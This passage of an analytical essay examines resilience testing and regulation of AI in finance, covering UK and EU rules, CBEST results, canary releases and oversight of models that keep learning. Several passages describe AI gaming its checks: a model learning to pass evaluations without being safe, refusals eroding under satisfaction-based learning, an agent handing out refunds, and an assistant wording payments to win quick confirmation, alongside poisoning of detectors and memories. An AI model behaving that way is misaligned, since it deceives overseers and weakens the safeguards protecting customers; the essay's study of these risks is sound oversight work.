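Shelby notes that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said its operational resilience rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets expectations that deal more directly with systems that keep learning. It covers every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), when a model recalibrates itself as data come in, banks must assess the sum of the changes over a long enough period to tell whether they need to step in, a check that the hiring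 tool that drifted by half a point a month also needed.

SS1/23 sets supervisory expectations but does not require models to pass a test. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It does not cover a card issuer without that permission, so the issuer can let small changes to a model add up without departing from it.

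### What regulators said in 2026

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The committee found that neither regulator ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

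Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, but agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. The Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of AI trading agents to find out when they might all sell at once and worsen a crash. This work would meet part of the committee's request, though Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test.

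Later statements were mostly about criminals who use AI to attack banks. In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said that the best models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's cyber abilities, and were faster and cheaper. In July, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, the ESAs, warned that an annual penetration test may no longer be enough, because attackers can exploit a new flaw long before the next test. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) recommends more frequent tests and, where possible, continuous monitoring. Neither statement introduced new requirements, and a bank could follow both closely without finding out whether criminals had poisoned its own fraud detector.

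### The case for a mandate

Customers can't observe how resilient a system is. A cardholder notices when a purchase fails, but can't tell which of two card issuers would recover faster from a new kind of fraud. An issuer that spends money on resilience therefore attracts few extra customers, and its competitors can save that money without losing customers.

The issuer also doesn't bear the full cost of a failure. Suppose a serious failure of the detector would cost €10 million, of which the issuer would bear €4 million and shops and cardholders the rest. A yearly test, with the repairs that follow it, costs €200,000 and cuts the chance of such a failure from 5% to 2%. This saves the issuer an average of €120,000 a year, so it loses money on the test. But the test is worth running because the issuer, shops and cardholders together save €300,000. Making the issuer liable for the other €6 million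 would also solve the problem, but only if the victims found out that the detector had failed, which is hard to notice when it degrades silently.

Shared suppliers add a risk that no single firm controls. Suppose five banks use five different fraud models, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about 3 in a billion. If all five banks instead use one supplier's model with the same 2% chance of failing, that chance rises to 2%, even though each bank's own risk is unchanged.

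The first EU-wide review of incident reports under DORA counted 3,383 major incidents, about a third of which had effects across borders, according to Finance Magnates' *EU’s First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*. The authorities blamed growing reliance on shared infrastructure and outside suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross-border ICT risks in finance* (2026). They also found that the direct impact on customers and transactions was generally limited, so the review is good evidence that failures spread but weaker evidence that the spread does great harm.

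The UK has had a regime for overseeing such suppliers directly since 2024. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, justified it by saying that when thousands of firms share a supplier, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other firms in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Several of the nine sell AI among other things, but none is mainly an AI developer. Breeden's letter leaves open the possibility of designating one if a failure of its AI services would threaten financial stability.

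The oversight covers only specific services, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. This responsibility is hard to meet with AI because a supplier may change its model without notice, which BaFin lists among the obstacles to testing, and a bank can't check the supplier's training data for poisoning. A bank also can't always switch to another supplier. After its 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England warned that large payments between institutions may be impossible to move elsewhere during a disruption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). Requiring the supplier to test would make more sense here than requiring each of its customers to do so separately.

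Test results expire, which is an argument for requiring repeated tests and monitoring, and against requiring only a single test before release. A single test would have missed both Instacart's loss of accuracy in the pandemic and the service agent that learned to hand out refunds, since both systems worked well at first. A law that required only that test could even do harm if customers took an old pass as proof that the current system was sound.

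### Objections and replies

Opponents of a mandate can point out that resilience measurements aren't ready. There is no agreed unit for the strength of an attack, and a result can depend on details that few legislators would think to specify. For example, if a law set a maximum failure rate for poisoned memories, Letta could pass or fail *MemoryDojo*'s tests depending on whether its memory already held harmless conversations.

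This is a strong objection to a universal pass mark, but firms could be required to run tests and disclose the results without one. Firms can also set their own limits in advance, as British firms do for disruptions to important services. A firm might set itself an easy test, but supervisors can reduce that risk by having outsiders choose the attacks, as in CBEST, the British counterpart of the EU's threat-led tests.

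Passing the test can also become the goal. A bank that faces the same attacks every year will learn to stop those attacks, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model under continuous evaluation may likewise learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. Changing the attacks and the people who design them helps. In CBEST, regulators strongly encourage firms to use a different testing company each time and look more closely at firms that don't. But these changes make results harder to compare, so a supervisor can't easily tell whether a bank has improved.

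The cost of testing falls most heavily on small firms. A test that costs €300,000 comes to 3 cents per customer for an issuer with 10 million cardholders and €3 for one with 100,000. Existing rules therefore require less of small firms. DORA reserves threat-led tests for institutions that meet certain criteria, and British regulators introduced a complementary scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring such tests to a wider range of firms. But lighter tests leave small issuers' customers less protected, and criminals can choose whom to attack. If 50 small issuers use the same supplier's model, they could split the cost of one test and pay €6,000 each. This saving shrinks if the model retrains separately on each issuer's data, because the 50 issuers then have 50 different models.

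The most serious objection is that retesting may delay security fixes. The attack phase of an EU threat-led test lasts at least 12 weeks. If every change to the detector required a new test, a flaw that an engineer could repair in a day would stay open for at least that long. Attackers who use AI can find and exploit flaws faster than before, so the delay is now more dangerous.

A sensible law would let the operator install an urgent fix at once and test it more fully afterwards. DORA's detailed rules already allow emergency changes with suitable safeguards. For high-risk systems, the ESAs suggest automated patching combined with automated tests, monitoring and a way to return to the old version. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* describes another safeguard, the canary release, in which a small group of users gets the new version first. Suppose the issuer sends 1% of its 2 million weekly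 genuine purchases through a repaired detector, or about 2,900 a day. If the old version wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000 and the new one blocks 1 in 100, the number of customers blocked in this group will rise from about 3 a day to 29, and the issuer will notice the increase the same day.

A canary release is much less useful for slow or rare failures. With a fraud rate of 0.2%, the canary group contains about 40 frauds a week, and some of their labels take a month to arrive. A copy of the model that learns only from this small group may also develop differently from one that learns from everybody. If the new version performs badly, going back to the old one reopens the security flaw, so the operator needs another option, such as the fallback rules, until engineers have a better fix.

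### Does required cyber testing improve security?

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments from a programme that has run for more than ten years. The attackers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Networks often lacked internal barriers, so an attacker who got into one part could move to others.

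These tests find weaknesses that firms had left open, and they seem to reveal more than self-assessment does. Firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers) above target in every area in the same cycle in which attackers succeeded 469 times. The two figures measure different things, since a firm can know a lot about likely attackers and still have weak passwords, but a regulator who saw only the ratings would have had little cause for concern.

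It is much less clear whether the tests lead to fewer incidents. The Bank says CBEST strengthens the sector's cyber resilience, but its report gives no incident rates and doesn't compare tested firms with untested ones. The 469 tactics don't show a trend either, because 2025 was the first year the Bank published this kind of analysis.

The same basic problems have persisted for years. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth anniversary, and the next year's round still found poorly protected passwords. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". One explanation is that firms repair the particular flaw a tester used without fixing its cause. The Bank warns against this. But different firms may take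 part each year, so a weakness could keep turning up even if every tested firm repaired it. Testers may also have become better at finding such weaknesses.

Counting incidents could take decades to show whether testing reduces them. Suppose 10% of firms have a serious incident in a normal year and a test halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to follow about 435 tested firms and 435 comparable untested ones for a year each. At 13 assessments a year, testing 435 firms would take more than 33 years. Supervisors could learn something sooner by retesting the same firms and publishing the share of old weaknesses that stayed repaired and the time defenders took to notice the attackers.

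The evidence for AI is even less direct, because the published weaknesses concern passwords, patches and networks rather than machine learning. A compulsory poisoning test would probably also find problems that firms had overlooked. That is a fair argument for requiring operators of important services to run such tests, but not for setting a pass mark, because nobody has shown which scores go with fewer failures.

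### Rules for systems that keep learning

The Oxford Martin essay suggests four measures for models that learn in use, but says that none is fully developed. These measures are much easier to apply to the fraud detector than to a personal assistant that learns separately for each of 100,000 users.

**Drift limits** would require a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and to be re-evaluated automatically if it goes further. The card issuer could run the release version and the current one on the same purchases each week, and retest when their lists of the 100 most suspicious cards have fewer than 60 cards in common. A good update against a new fraud would also cross this limit, so crossing it should trigger a test, not an automatic return to the old version. The issuer still has to monitor errors, because if it stops retraining, the two lists stay identical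 however much fraudsters change their methods.

Checking each copy of the assistant with 200 requests a month would produce 20 million answers to mark. If 1% of the copies crossed the limit, 1,000 would need a full evaluation. If each evaluation took a specialist half a day, they would take 500 working days every month. The provider would have to automate nearly all of this work or check only a sample of copies, but checking a sample could miss a user's faulty copy.

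**Update logs** would record what a model learned in use, so that investigators could trace a failure to the original training, later learning or both. The issuer's log would have 52 entries a year, each with the dates of the training data and the test results. The assistant's log would contain its users' emails and medical questions. The provider could keep each log on the user's device and open it only after an incident, but then nobody would notice if the same learned fault appeared in thousands of copies.

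Separating a model's stable parts from its learning parts is meant to protect safe behaviour from being overwritten. The essay describes how overwriting can happen without an attack. A coding assistant refuses a request, and the user objects that they are a security professional testing their own network, which is usually true. A model that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less often, since in an ordinary neural network learning can change the weights behind refusals like any others.

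The issuer can keep its €500 daily cap on unconfirmed spending outside the classifier, where training data can't alter it. The assistant's provider could also require the user to confirm every payment to a new recipient. But the assistant might learn to describe payments in ways that get them confirmed fastest, which would weaken the safeguard even though the rule stayed the same. Keeping limits outside the model works best when they can be written as simple rules, unlike a broad instruction such as "don't help criminals".

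**Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with real-time monitoring by regulators. At the card issuer, investigators establish within a day or so how many of the checked cards were fraudulent, which would give a regulator a useful figure to track. Nobody routinely checks whether a personal assistant's advice was right, so a regulator monitoring 100,000 assistants would collect a lot of private information but learn little about their errors.

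The essay also proposes that evaluators state how long they expect a result to remain valid, which would take little effort. For example, an evaluator could state that the fraud detector's result should hold for a month and the assistant's for 40 sessions. A more ambitious proposal is to check inside the model after each update that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but according to the essay, the tools for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns don't exist yet.

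### Who should have the duty?

Some laws determine which models to regulate before anyone uses them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with computing power above a high threshold. Training compute is a rough indicator of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use. Two copies of a model might be below the threshold and equally harmless at release. If one is then used for a year in a pharmaceutical laboratory, it might learn enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and an audit before release would not have detected that ability.

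Some legal scholars would rather regulate the companies that build AI than the models themselves. Wilf-Townsend thinks models that keep learning while in use are a problem for this approach too, because important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the difficulty of assigning liability with the example of an insurance agent. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An agent who uses the adapted tool for a long time then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to notice or prevent it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of them should be liable, although he sees a strong argument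 for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal.

He suggests that regulators may either look at each user's copy or regulate how developers allow their models to change. For a testing duty, the second approach seems better. The developer writes the update rule and can run it through hundreds of simulated histories before release, including histories of insurance agents. The software company can repeat those tests with its own changes. The agent can't run these tests, but could reasonably be required to report strange results and install corrections.

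When Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a human brain does, and he stresses that his predictions are speculative. Who must test is already a practical question for assistants that store notes, though their developers could at least let the insurance agent read and correct the notes.
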